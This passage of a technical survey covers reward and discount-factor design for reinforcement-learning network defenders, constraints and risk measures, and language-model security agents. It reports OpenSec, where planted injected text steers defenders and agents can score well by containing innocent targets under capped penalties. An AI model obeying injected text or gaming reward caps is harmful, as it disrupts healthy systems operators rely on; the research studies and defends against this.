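Here R is the largest reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state. N is the number of policies that could be optimal at the planning γ under some model of the environment. The left-hand term is the loss from planning short-sightedly, which disappears when γ reaches γ_eval. Errors in the model cause the loss in the right-hand term, which grows with γ and shrinks as the data increase.

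This resembles overfitting because N, the number of policies that could be optimal, grows with γ. When γ is 0, the only optimal policy takes the highest immediate reward in every state, so N is 1. In a problem with ten states and two actions, N grows to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies as γ approaches 1. With more policies to choose from, the agent is more likely to pick one that only fits chance patterns in its data.

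The bound is too loose to use for calculating γ. With γ_eval at 0.99, γ at 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the left-hand term alone is 90, although no policy can earn more than 100. The experiments are more persuasive. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, set the evaluation γ to 0.99, and gave the agent between 5 and 50 recorded runs of ten steps each. The best planning γ averaged roughly 0.4 to 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. They found the same pattern in a larger planning task, where it was best to look further ahead as the planner ran more simulations.

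Most network defenders learn directly from experience, without estimating a model first. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) proves that, for a standard way of estimating values in this kind of learning, lowering the discount factor from γ_eval to γ is equivalent to keeping it at γ_eval, rescaling the rewards and the learning rate, and adding a penalty on large value estimates. The penalty is (γ_eval − γ)/(2γ) times the square of the estimate, so training at 0.9 instead of 0.99 gives a coefficient of 0.05. This stops the agent from reacting strongly to a few lucky or unlucky episodes.

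They tested this on simulated robots, with 20 training runs for each setting, and scored the results without discounting. With 200,000 steps of training data, a γ of around 0.99 worked best. With less data, lower values were generally better, though results differed widely between robots. An ordinary penalty on the size of the network's parameters sometimes helped more than a lower γ and sometimes less.

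Amit and colleagues show that the penalty implied by a lower γ acts weakly on states the agent seldom visits, and that lowering γ helps less when the data cover the states unevenly. A competent defender seldom sees its most important server under attack, so its value estimates for those states may benefit least.

A lower training γ can also cross a switching point. A team that values outcomes at γ = 0.99 but trains at 0.9 would teach its agent that restoring a user host is never worthwhile. Multiplying the user-host penalty by 11, to 1.1 points per step, would return the break-even probability to the intended 10%. But this correction works only for lasting compromises, and would penalize a single-step infection far too heavily.

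For teams with limited data, Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing the planning γ by cross-validation. The team splits its records into parts, for example three. It builds a model from two, computes a policy for each candidate γ, and scores each policy in a model built from the third, always using the evaluation γ. After repeating this with each part held out, it keeps the candidate with the best average score. On the random problems, this came close to the best fixed γ at every data size. It can favour short-sighted policies when the held-out part is small, because a model built from few records makes the environment look more predictable than it is.

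A defence team with a fast simulator can generate as much data as it wants, so it has less need for a low γ to prevent overfitting. But more data won't correct differences between the simulator and the real network. A long plan may depend on details that the simulator models incorrectly, and cross-validation inside the same simulator wouldn't reveal these errors. A better test would be to train agents at different values of γ, then compare them on a second simulator or an emulated network.

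### Experiments that vary the discount factor

Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports an early sweep of both γ and an action-related penalty on three tasks in the game SafeLife. In these tasks, an agent crosses a grid of living patterns and loses points for disturbing them. As before, λ is the weight on side effects.

In the pattern-removal task, only λ varied. Below about 0.35, its exact value made little difference to performance or side effects. Above that, performance dropped quickly, and side effects soon fell almost to zero because the agent had stopped attempting the task. No value in between gave a reasonable compromise, because performance fell before side effects did, and agents in that range did badly on both.

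In the pattern-creation task, the researchers kept γ at 0.97 to help the agent learn. An inexperienced agent that builds a pattern usually destroys it by accident soon afterward. If building earns 1 point and destroying the pattern ten steps later loses 1 point, the net discounted reward is 0.26 points at γ = 0.97 but only 0.01 at γ = 0.999. At the higher value, an inexperienced agent would have had almost no incentive to build. The lower γ strengthened that incentive, but it also made the agent give less weight to what later happened to its patterns. Even so, every agent in this sweep scored worse than one that did nothing, on a measure that penalized side effects heavily.

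Only the navigation task varied γ together with λ. The researchers expected a higher γ to help agents find distant exits, but γ had little effect on the overall score, while λ had a much larger one. This may be because a shorter route beats a longer one at any γ when reaching the exit is the only goal. None of the settings taught agents to walk through the robust patterns and avoid the fragile ones. The result is therefore weak evidence about tasks in which penalties and rewards arrive at different times.

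Few security experiments vary γ, and the most extensive recent one concerns a task in which γ should not matter. *SA-DRL* (Ferdous, Islam and Islam, 2026) trained agents to label 2,000 programs as ransomware or harmless. It compared four algorithms, two reward functions and four values of γ, from 0.1 to 0.99, with 15 training runs for each combination. The best agent by the paper's criteria used a γ of 0.1 and missed 0.8% of the ransomware. With PPO and a related algorithm, a high γ led agents to miss more ransomware.

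The agent's label has no influence on which program it sees next, so future rewards add the same amount to the value of both labels, and the best policy is identical at every γ. Any differences must come from learning, as a higher γ adds the noise of later, unrelated programs to each decision. They aren't evidence that far-sightedness itself makes agents less careful. The results support using a γ near 0 when decisions don't affect one another. They don't show which γ suits a defender whose actions change the network.

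Changing the reward function had the effect that the one-step rule predicts. One version gave +1 for a correct label and −1 for any error, which puts the break-even point at 50%. The other changed the penalties to −2 for a miss and −0.5 for a false alarm, which lowers the break-even point to 33%. With the second version, the share of ransomware that the agents missed fell by 43% on average, while the false-alarm rate rose by 0.2 percentage points.

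For defenders that do change the network, researchers usually pick one discount factor and keep it. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025), which treats the game as a decision problem with a partly hidden state, uses 0.99 throughout. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers on reinforcement learning for security and found that 39 left some part of the problem unclear. They checked the states, actions, rewards and transitions but not the discount factor, although their own definition of a decision problem includes it.

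Without such experiments, a designer has to rely on the derivations and a small sweep of their own. Training several agents at each of three or four values of γ, on either side of the calculated switching points, would show whether the behaviour changes at those points. The designer needs to score all the agents with the same evaluation γ, because returns computed with different discount factors are not comparable.

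### Objectives with different discount factors

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that adding values computed with different discount factors can produce an agent that forever postpones what it plans to do. A designer might combine values this way by using a low γ for availability, because an hour of downtime matters mostly on the day it happens, and a high γ for security, because stolen customer records can do harm for years.

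In Pitis's example, an agent chooses at each step between work and play. Play earns 0.5 points with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 points with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

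The best plan is to play once and then work on every step after that. On the next step, however, the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It therefore always plays, which is the worst plan in the table. A defender that chose each night between installing updates and keeping the service up could keep putting off the updates in the same way.

Pitis proves that the problem is general. If the objectives can have different discount factors, no reward that depends only on the current state and action can give combined preferences that meet all three conditions: they are rational in the usual sense, they do not change merely because time has passed, and they rank two options equally whenever every objective does.

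The solution is to let the agent track a weight for each objective, which is multiplied by that objective's own discount factor after each step. In the example, both weights start at 1, and after one step play has a weight of 0.5 and work has 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan. This adds only one number per objective to what the agent observes.

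This consistency can make a defender that runs for a long time neglect its later users. If availability has a discount factor of 0.9 and security has 0.99, then after 100 steps the weight on availability, relative to security, is less than a ten-thousandth of its starting value. The agent would then take services offline with hardly any regard for users, because downtime at step 100 mattered little as judged at step 0. Pitis offers two compromises. The designer can reset the weights at regular intervals, or let the influence of old preferences fade gradually. Both give up some consistency so that later users' interests still count.

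A designer can often keep the agent from repeatedly changing its plan by using one discount factor and representing how long each harm lasts. The simulator can penalize downtime only while users are waiting, and penalize stolen records on every step after the theft. Security failures then affect the agent's reward for longer than downtime does, because their harm lasts longer.

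## Using constraints, priorities and risk measures instead of weights

In a weighted sum of rewards, a large enough benefit can offset any harm, and only average outcomes count. A weighted sum is the wrong form when operators have a set limit, such as two hours of downtime a month, because no fixed weight is certain to keep the agent within that limit. It also misrepresents the preferences of a team that would never trade one objective for another, or of a team that would accept a worse average to avoid a rare disaster.

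### A budget instead of a price

A constrained agent maximises its expected return while keeping expected harm within a budget:

maximise J_R, subject to J_C ≤ d

J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected total of a harm that the simulator records separately, and d is the budget. Of the two earlier defenders, A loses 5 points per episode to intrusions and 40 to downtime, and B loses 12 and 15. Suppose the team wants to minimise intrusion losses while keeping average downtime losses to at most 25 points per episode. Only B meets this budget on its own, but the best solution is to use A in 40% of episodes and B in the rest. Downtime losses then average 25 points, and intrusion losses average 9.2 instead of B's 12.

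Training usually enforces the budget with a Lagrange multiplier, λ:

score = J_R − λ × (J_C − d)

new λ = λ + η × (J_C − d), or 0 if that is negative

The step size η sets how fast λ changes. λ acts as a weight on harm. It rises while the agent is over budget and falls while the agent is under budget. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls λ a learned price of constraint violation.

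In the example, when λ is below 0.28, training favours defender A, which is 15 points over budget, so λ rises by 15η per episode. Above 0.28, training favours defender B, which is 10 points under budget, so λ falls by 10η per episode. If the policy switches promptly, A runs in 40% of episodes, which is the right mixture. But λ never settles, and the policy in use when training stops is either over budget or weaker on security than the budget allows.

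In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give an example in which no fixed weights work. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in a third place between them. Tossing a coin at every step to choose between the two available moves solves the problem. But whatever the weights, some policy that neglects one of the two regions scores at least as well. The authors instead make λ an input to the policy and keep updating it after training. They prove that the long-run averages then meet every requirement, provided that some policy could meet them all with some margin. Individual episodes can still violate the requirements by a lot.

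The multiplier can also overshoot. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain that the usual update accumulates past violations, which makes harm swing above and below the budget during training. They add terms that respond to the current violation and its rate of change. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out that, for a fixed policy, the optimal multiplier jumps from zero to its maximum as soon as harm exceeds the budget. Their replacement rises gradually and can start rising before average harm reaches the budget.

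A budget in the training code doesn't prove that the agent keeps to it. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared a well-chosen fixed multiplier, the usual update and the method of Stooke and colleagues on eight simulated robot tasks, with ten training runs for each setting. No method was consistently best. These are the averages for one navigation task:

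| Method | Return, limit of 10 | Harm, limit of 10 | Return, limit of 25 | Harm, limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ | 5.80 | 8.49 | 23.80 | 25.48 |
| Usual update | 6.62 | 9.06 | 22.83 | 25.52 |
| Stooke and colleagues' update | 22.34 | 27.47 | 24.73 | 30.84 |

The last method achieved its high return at the stricter limit by exceeding that limit. Its rate-of-change term was switched off in this comparison, so better tuning might have helped. In the other two rows, lowering the limit from 25 to 10 reduced the return by more than 70%.

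Budgets and weights also have different effects when conditions change. If attacks become more common, a defender retrained on the same weights will restore more machines, because more Restores are worth their penalty. A defender retrained on the same budget for Restores can't do so once it has used the whole budget. Instead, its λ rises and it acts only on stronger evidence. A budget for interventions therefore keeps the defender restrained even if losses rise, whereas a budget for intrusion losses makes it intervene more if that is needed to keep losses down. Neither budget rewards the agent for staying below the limit.

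Security researchers have used multipliers without a fixed budget. *Multi-Objective Policy Optimization for Effective and Cost-Conscious Penetration Testing* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent that breaks into simulated networks to find their weaknesses. Every action has a cost of 1, and the agent chooses the action with the highest estimated reward minus λ times its estimated cost. After each episode, λ rises if the episode cost more than the average of past episodes and falls if it cost less. Because the rule compares costs only with past costs, λ stays the same if every episode costs 500 points, and falls if costs are falling. A defender with a real limit on downtime should compare each episode with that limit instead.

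### When no policy can meet the budget

If no policy can meet the budget, every update raises λ, and the ordinary reward counts for less and less. In CAGE 2, for example, the attacker always holds one user host, so no policy can meet a budget of zero compromised machines if that host is counted. The agent would end up reducing compromises regardless of downtime.

Training may also break down when a constraint is impossible to meet. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that was given the impossible constraint of never touching the ground. The constraint's multiplier grew without limit, the agent's value estimates diverged and its performance collapsed. Normalising the multipliers kept them bounded and prevented the instability.

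A designer can check a budget in advance by training one agent only to minimise the harm. If that agent averages 8 points of harm, a budget of 5 is probably unachievable, and a budget of 8 would require the agent to focus entirely on minimising harm. If λ is still rising at the end of training, the budget may also be too low.

### How a discounted budget hides late harm

Many constrained agents have a budget for harm, and discount harm in the same way as reward. *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang, 2022) shows that such a budget limits a weighted average of harm, with most of the weight on steps up to the effective horizon. With γ at 0.99, a 100-point failure uses 90 points of the budget at step 10 but only 0.66 at step 500. An agent can therefore stay within the budget by postponing the failure.

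Converting an acceptable rate of harm into a discounted budget can hide harm that happens late. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives the conversion d ≈ rate/(1−γ), so allowing harm on 10% of steps at γ = 0.99 gives a budget of 10. The formula assumes that harm is spread evenly over time. An agent that does no harm for 300 steps and then does harm on each of the next 700 has a discounted total of only 4.9, less than half the budget, although it did harm on 70% of steps.

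In episodes of fixed length, the designer can discount rewards but add up harm without discounting. The agent then has two discount factors, so it may keep postponing its plans, which is the problem Pitis warned about.

Another option is to tighten the budget. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a limit δ on the probability of any violation between steps 0 and T. Without discounting, it is enough to allow an average of δ/(T+1) violations per step, which keeps the expected number of violations to δ. With discounting, the allowance has to be small enough to cover the case where every violation comes at the last step:

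allowance per step = δ × γᵀ × (1 − γ)/(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)

With γ at 0.99 and T at 100, this is 42% below the undiscounted allowance. With T at 1,000, it is more than 2,000 times smaller, which leaves the agent almost no freedom. Tightening is therefore practical only if episodes are not much longer than the effective horizon.

Even an undiscounted budget for expected harm limits only the average. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) notes that such a budget does not directly express compliance on each request. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, argue that it lets an agent violate safety requirements in particular states. They instead estimate the probability that the agent never enters an unsafe state.

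The probability of avoiding violations can be discounted to make it easier to learn. It then becomes the probability of no violation before a random stopping time, which can hide the risk of later violations. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of a violation on every step, its discounted safety value at γ = 0.99 is 0.91, but its chance of completing 1,000 steps safely is only 37%.

### Putting one objective first

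A priority order, also called a lexicographic order, uses a second objective only to choose among policies that are equally good on the first. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that learn policies under such an order. If safety comes first, the designer doesn't need to know in advance how much of it is attainable, because the agent finds the best attainable level. If no policy can prevent every intrusion, the agent minimises intrusions first and downtime second. This is guaranteed only for the policy that training eventually reaches, so the agent may still behave unsafely while it is learning.

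The main objection to a strict order is that a tiny gain on the first objective overrides any loss on the second. With intrusions first, defender A beats B, but a defender that lost 4.99 points to intrusions and 4,000 to downtime would beat them both. If the order is reversed and minimising Restores comes first, the best policy never uses one, which can lead to heavy losses like the passive defender's against B-line.

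A strict priority order is also hard to apply to learned values. Two estimates are almost never exactly equal, so random error in the estimates for the first objective would determine nearly every choice.

Tolerances and thresholds address both problems. Skalse and colleagues let the agent treat actions as equal on the first objective if their values differ by no more than a tolerance. If the team applied a tolerance of 7 points to whole policies, B would count as equal to A on the first objective, and the team would then choose B because it does better on downtime. A tolerance on each action needs to be much smaller because the losses add up. Skalse and colleagues show that the total loss on the first objective can reach the tolerance divided by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.1 per action could lose up to 10 points.

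A tolerance is set relative to the best attainable result, while a threshold is an absolute level. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates a tolerance with a traveller who accepts a journey up to 20% slower than the fastest possible. A tolerance suits a network where nobody knows how low intrusion losses can go, and a threshold suits a legal or contractual requirement.

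*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives a short algorithm for the threshold method. The agent keeps the actions whose estimated value on the first objective reaches the threshold, then applies the next objective to those that remain. If no action reaches the threshold, it keeps only the best ones on that objective. An agent given an impossible safety threshold therefore still keeps the safest available actions, and there is no multiplier that could grow without limit. The paper acknowledges that the threshold may be somewhat arbitrary, but operators can often defend a figure such as a 1% chance of losing a server more easily than an abstract weight.

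In practice, priorities and constraints often overlap. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent from recorded data, first to minimise harm and then to earn reward. During the reward phase, a harm budget limits how much harm is allowed, and a Lagrange multiplier discourages the agent from unlearning safety.

### Measuring the bad tail

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst cases, can replace the ordinary average as the training objective. For the worst 5% of episodes, the cutoff is the value at risk, the loss that 95% of episodes do not exceed. The earlier policy that always lost 10 points still loses an average of 10 in its worst 5% of episodes, but the one that lost 1,000 points in one episode out of a hundred loses an average of 200.

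An agent trained on a budget for average harm can keep a bad tail. *Saute RL* (2022) compares several methods on a task in which a simulated car drives to a series of goals. The last two columns give the harm that the worst 10% and the worst 1% of episodes exceeded:

| Training method | Task score | Average harm | Worst 10% | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
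| Multiplier, usual update | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| Multiplier, Stooke and colleagues' update | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté, which tracks the remaining budget | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

Stooke and colleagues' update reduced average harm by almost a third but made the worst 1% of episodes worse. These figures come from training episodes, and the researchers were comparing their own method with the others, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere.

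Tabas and colleagues show how an ordinary multiplier can control the tail of the harm distribution if the designer changes how harm is counted. To limit the probability of a serious violation, the designer counts 1 whenever harm reaches a chosen level and 0 otherwise. To limit severity, the designer counts only the amount by which harm exceeds the level. If this excess averages at most δ, CVaR over the worst share q of cases is at most the level plus δ/q. With a level of 10, an average excess of 0.5 and q at 5%, the bound is 20. The cases are individual steps, with earlier steps weighted more heavily, so the bound doesn't apply to the worst 5% of whole episodes.

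Entropic risk uses every outcome but gives bad ones exponentially more influence:

entropic value of G = −(1/β) × ln(average of e^(−βG))

G is the return, and β sets the degree of risk aversion. The entropic value approaches the average return as β approaches 0 and the worst possible return as β grows.

Thoppe and colleagues apply this criterion to the two-action example from the section on the discount factor, with γ at 0.9 and β at 0.1. The risky action earns 1 point and has a 1% chance of a failure worth −100. If it doesn't fail, the agent can play safe from then on, which is worth 0. The average inside the formula is 0.01 × e¹⁰ + 0.99 × 1, or about 221, of which the unlikely failure contributes 220. The entropic value of the next state is −10 × ln(221), or about −54. Discounting this by 0.9 and adding the immediate point makes the risky action worth −47.59, so the agent plays safe, whereas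 one that maximises its average return would take the risk.

By the same formula, the choice reverses once β exceeds about 0.0021, so a far smaller β would have been enough. At β = 0.1, the agent would take the gamble only if the chance of failure were below about 1 in 190,000 per step, compared with about 1 in 90 for an agent with no risk aversion. Risk aversion this strong could stop an agent from doing useful work.

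β also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. A team that rescales its rewards to make training more stable has to divide β by the same factor.

Risk aversion often makes a network defender intervene more. Suppose a Restore loses 1 point for certain, while waiting has a 1% chance of losing 50. Waiting loses only 0.5 points on average, so a risk-neutral agent waits. For a risk-averse agent with β at 0.1, waiting has an entropic value of −9.1, so it restores the machine.

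Discounting complicates entropic risk because it shrinks later gains and losses. If an agent applies the criterion to its whole discounted return, β is effectively multiplied by γ at each step. With γ at 0.9, risk aversion falls to about half a per cent of its original level after 50 steps, so the best action in the same state can change over time. Thoppe and colleagues keep β constant by applying the criterion separately at each step. This gives a single policy for every step, but it isn't always the best policy for the whole discounted return.

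### Risk aversion and discounting together

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) shows how strongly these two choices interact. An agent on a grid can move only up or right and has to choose one of six targets along the diagonal. Each target is two moves further away than the one before. The fourth target has a certain payoff, and each of the other five has two equally likely payoffs.

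The researchers compared ordinary discounting at γ = 0.8 with hyperbolic discounting, under which a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + t):

| Target | Possible payoffs | Weight, γ = 0.8 | Weight, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 or 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 70 or 0 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 40 or 10 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 70 or 20 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 40 or 30 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

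They crossed the two discount functions with three levels of risk aversion, and each of the six combinations had a different best target:

| Criterion | Best target, γ = 0.8 | Best target, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 2 | 1 |
| Entropic, β = 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Entropic, β = 1.5 | 4 | 6 |

Hyperbolic discounting shifts the risk-neutral agent to an earlier target and both risk-averse agents to later ones, because it penalises delay heavily at first and lightly later on. With γ at 0.8, two more moves always reduce a payoff's value to 64%. Under hyperbolic discounting, they reduce it to 50% between the first two targets but only to 83% between the last two.

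The risk-neutral agent is choosing between the first two targets. The second has a 75% higher average payoff, which makes up for a reduction to 64% but not to 50%.

The risk-averse agents place little value on either, since both can give zero reward, so they choose among the later targets. At β = 1.5, the main alternatives are a certain reward of 20 at target 4 and a reward of at least 30 at target 6. With γ at 0.8, even the better reward at target 6 is worth less than the certain one at target 4. Under hyperbolic discounting, the worse reward at target 6 is worth 30/12 = 2.5, the same as the certain 20/8, so waiting for target 6 is never worse and can be better. The comparison between targets 3 and 5 works the same way at β = 0.5.

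The grid is an exact calculation designed to separate these effects, so it doesn't show how often they matter in practice. But it does show that a designer can't predict the effect of a new discount function without knowing the agent's attitude to risk, so the two settings need testing together.

### Adjusting the penalty from outcomes

A Lagrange multiplier normally stops changing when training ends. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose adjusting the strength of a conservatism penalty while the agent is in use. As in attainable utility preservation, the penalty grows with an action's difference from a conservative baseline action, but the differences can come from any set of scores. After each action, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates λ:

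new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the target for the average loss. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.1, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. So 19 harmless actions cancel one fully harmful action, which is a harm rate of 1 in 20.

Overman and Bayati prove that after n actions, the average loss is at most:

α + [(λ_safe − λ_start)/η + 1]/n

λ_safe is the level above which the agent always chooses the baseline. If it is 2 and λ starts at 0, the bound is 26% after 100 actions, 7.1% after 1,000 and 5.2% after 10,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, including one chosen by an adversary. If the system learns of each loss up to D actions late, the bound increases by D/n. Random errors in the observed losses also weaken it, but their effect fades over time if they average to zero.

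The proof assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss, but a network defender can suffer a loss by doing nothing. If the agent waits and an intruder does damage, the rule raises λ, which makes the agent even more likely to wait. The penalty could keep growing while the attack spreads. The method would suit a defender better if it had a safe fallback, such as passing the decision to a person who responds quickly.

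The system also has to find out about the losses, and an intrusion may stay hidden for months. The guarantee limits the average loss, so it gives little assurance about very rare catastrophes, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. λ also keeps falling during long quiet periods. After 1,000 harmless actions it would be 5 points lower, and if it fell below zero, the agent would gain by departing from the baseline. Stopping λ at zero prevents this without weakening the guarantee.

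### Which form suits which situation

| Form | Situation it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | People accept a price for every outcome and care about averages | Rare disasters count only for their share of the average |
| Budget for expected harm | Operators have a limit in real units, such as hours of downtime a month | Individual episodes can exceed it, and discounting can hide late harm |
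| Limit on the probability of a violation | A single violation is serious, whatever the average | A very low limit may leave no workable policy |
| Priority order with a tolerance | One objective clearly comes first, and nobody knows what level is attainable | Too small a tolerance lets trivial gains decide |
| CVaR | The worst few per cent of cases matter most, and the simulator can generate many of them | Estimates of the tail depend on few cases |
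| Entropic risk | Every outcome matters, but large losses matter disproportionately | The right β depends on the scale of the rewards |
| Adjusting λ during use | Harms are frequent and quickly visible, and a harmless fallback exists | If the fallback does harm, the rule can make matters worse |

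## Reward penalties for language-model agents in security work

A language model can also act as a defender, reading alerts and logs as text and calling tools to isolate a machine or block a domain. The break-even rule still applies to its rewards. However, training usually scores a whole investigation at once, with little or no discounting, and a common training algorithm can cancel the effect of a penalty's size.

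### One score for a whole investigation

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a single tool call can take hundreds of them. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 per token, 500 tokens of reasoning would cut the final reward to less than 1% of its full value. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) gives the same value as typical for agents rewarded only at the end of an episode. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), only the last token of the episode earns a reward.

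When the discount factor γ is 1, any pressure to hurry or hold back has to come from per-step penalties, step limits or the final score. In *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the final score is a weighted sum in which task completion has the largest weight, alongside criteria such as style. In *RetroAgent* (2026), which plans chemical syntheses, a completed plan earns 1 point, minus penalties for a long route and heavy use of the search budget. A failed plan loses 1 point regardless of how much of the budget it used. A security agent with this kind of reward would have a reason to finish quickly when it expected to succeed, but no reason to stop early when it expected to fail.

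Some training still discounts rewards by turn, where a turn is one message or tool call. *ProCredit* (2026) shows that with a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, a longer run earns less credit than a shorter one that makes the same progress. At the first turn, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.63 in a 10-turn investigation and 0.38 in a 20-turn one. A defender therefore gains by cutting its investigation short if it expects to succeed, and by dragging it out if it expects a penalty at the end, because delay shrinks penalties too.

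A single score also makes it harder to learn which actions helped. *TRACE* (2026) points out that a final score can rank a successful run above a failed one but can't separate useful tool calls from redundant or harmful ones in the same run. If a defender isolates one infected server and two clean ones, a reward for stopping the attack credits all three actions equally. Deducting points for isolating the clean servers lowers the total, but the agent must still compare many runs to learn which actions lost those points.

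### OpenSec

In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) built a simulator to test whether language models can respond to an attack without disrupting healthy systems. Each attack begins with a phishing email, after which the attacker uses stolen credentials, moves to other machines, reads data and tries to send it out. The attacker is also a language model, but it is limited to a fixed sequence of stages. By default, the defender has 15 steps to search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate hosts, block domains, reset user accounts and submit a report. Every scenario also contains injected text, which the attacker plants to steer the defender's actions.

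The simulator has 160 training scenarios and 60 evaluation scenarios, and scores the defender as follows:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct containment action | +1 |
| Wrongful containment action | −0.5, with a cap for each category |
| Each step | −0.1 |
| Acting on injected text | −2 per violation |
| Each detail of the attack identified correctly | +1 |
| Each detail left unknown | −0.5 |
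| Failing to contain the attack | 0 |

If a target is malicious with probability p, containing it scores p − 0.5 × (1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is above one third. If containment takes an extra step, the 0.1-point step penalty raises this threshold to 40%. Once the agent reaches the cap on wrongful containments, another mistake loses only the 0.1 points for the step, so containment raises the expected score whenever p is above 10%.

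Suppose a case involves three malicious targets (a host, a domain and a user account) and nine innocent ones. Containing all 12 earns 3 points but loses 4.5 for the mistakes and 1.2 for the steps, so the total is −2.7. If the penalty for mistakes were capped at 0.5 points in each of the three categories, the mistakes would lose only 1.5 points, and containing everything would score +0.3, which is better than doing nothing.

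Barnes acknowledges that a model can score well this way, and attributes this to both the caps and the lack of a penalty for missed containment. Without one, an agent that isolates the wrong server while the attack continues loses only half a point. But adding a 1-point penalty for each missed target would not discourage excessive containment, because it would lower the break-even point from 33% to 20% and the agent would contain targets on weaker evidence.

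The step penalty also limits how much checking is worthwhile. Conclusive evidence about one target is worth at most a third of a point, so a check that needs more than three steps isn't worth taking unless it also helps with the report.

Barnes ran four models on 40 episodes each, without training them on these rewards:

| Model | Average reward | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrongful containment | Average step of first containment |
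|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.07 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 3.45 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 2.61 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.37 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

The models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they often took containment actions against innocent targets as well. In most cases, they did so without first fetching trusted evidence about the target. Injected text that fitted the context led to violations in 15% to 25% of cases, while crude instructions rarely did.

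Sonnet 4.5's low rate of wrongful containment comes mostly from acting less often, though Barnes calls the model partially calibrated. It made at least one mistake in 72% of the episodes where it contained anything, compared with 70% for DeepSeek 3.2. The sample is also small, and Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 differ by only five episodes.

The two models that used containment most often earned the highest rewards. All four took about 0.43 wrongful containment actions for each correct one, so roughly 70% were correct. At that rate, an action earns 0.55 points on average before the step penalty. Operators who wanted containment only when the agent was at least 70% sure would need to raise the penalty for a mistake from 0.5 to 2.33 points.

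Barnes did not test other penalty ratios, and the four models were not trained with these rewards, so their results show only their existing behavior. The paper includes one small run that trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the rewards. After training, the model made a wrongful containment in 70% of episodes and submitted a report in only 25%. Barnes compares it with Sonnet 4.5, not with the same model before training, so the run doesn't show what the rewards changed.

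### Severity weights for a web agent

Agents that use websites have to avoid traps such as fake download buttons. In *Don't Click That*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to check each click before the agent makes it. This model labels the click legitimate, ineffective or deceptive, and outputs a confidence score. A correct label earns a reward equal to the score, and a wrong label incurs a penalty equal to a multiple of it. The multiple includes a severity weight, which is 10 for approving a deceptive click, 1 for rejecting a legitimate one, and between 1 and 2 for errors about ineffective clicks.

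With the severity weights, approving a click scores better than calling it deceptive only when the chance of deception is below 2/13, or about 15%. Without them, the threshold would be 50%. These thresholds hold if the evaluator states the same confidence either way and the reward's other adjustments are ignored. Removing the weights raised the rate of fatal errors, in which the evaluator approves a deceptive click, from 9.75% to 27.53%. The share of clicks it judged correctly also fell, from 55.9% to 51.4%, so the weights reduced fatal errors without lowering overall accuracy.

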